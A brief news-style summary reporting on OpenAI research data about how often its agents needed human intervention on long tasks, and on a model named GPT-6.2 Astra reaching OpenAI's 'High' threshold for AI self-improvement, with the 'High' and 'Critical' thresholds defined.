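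Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's research data, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes is its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines "High" as being as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its higher threshold, "Critical", covers AI that can carry out or greatly accelerate the research itself.
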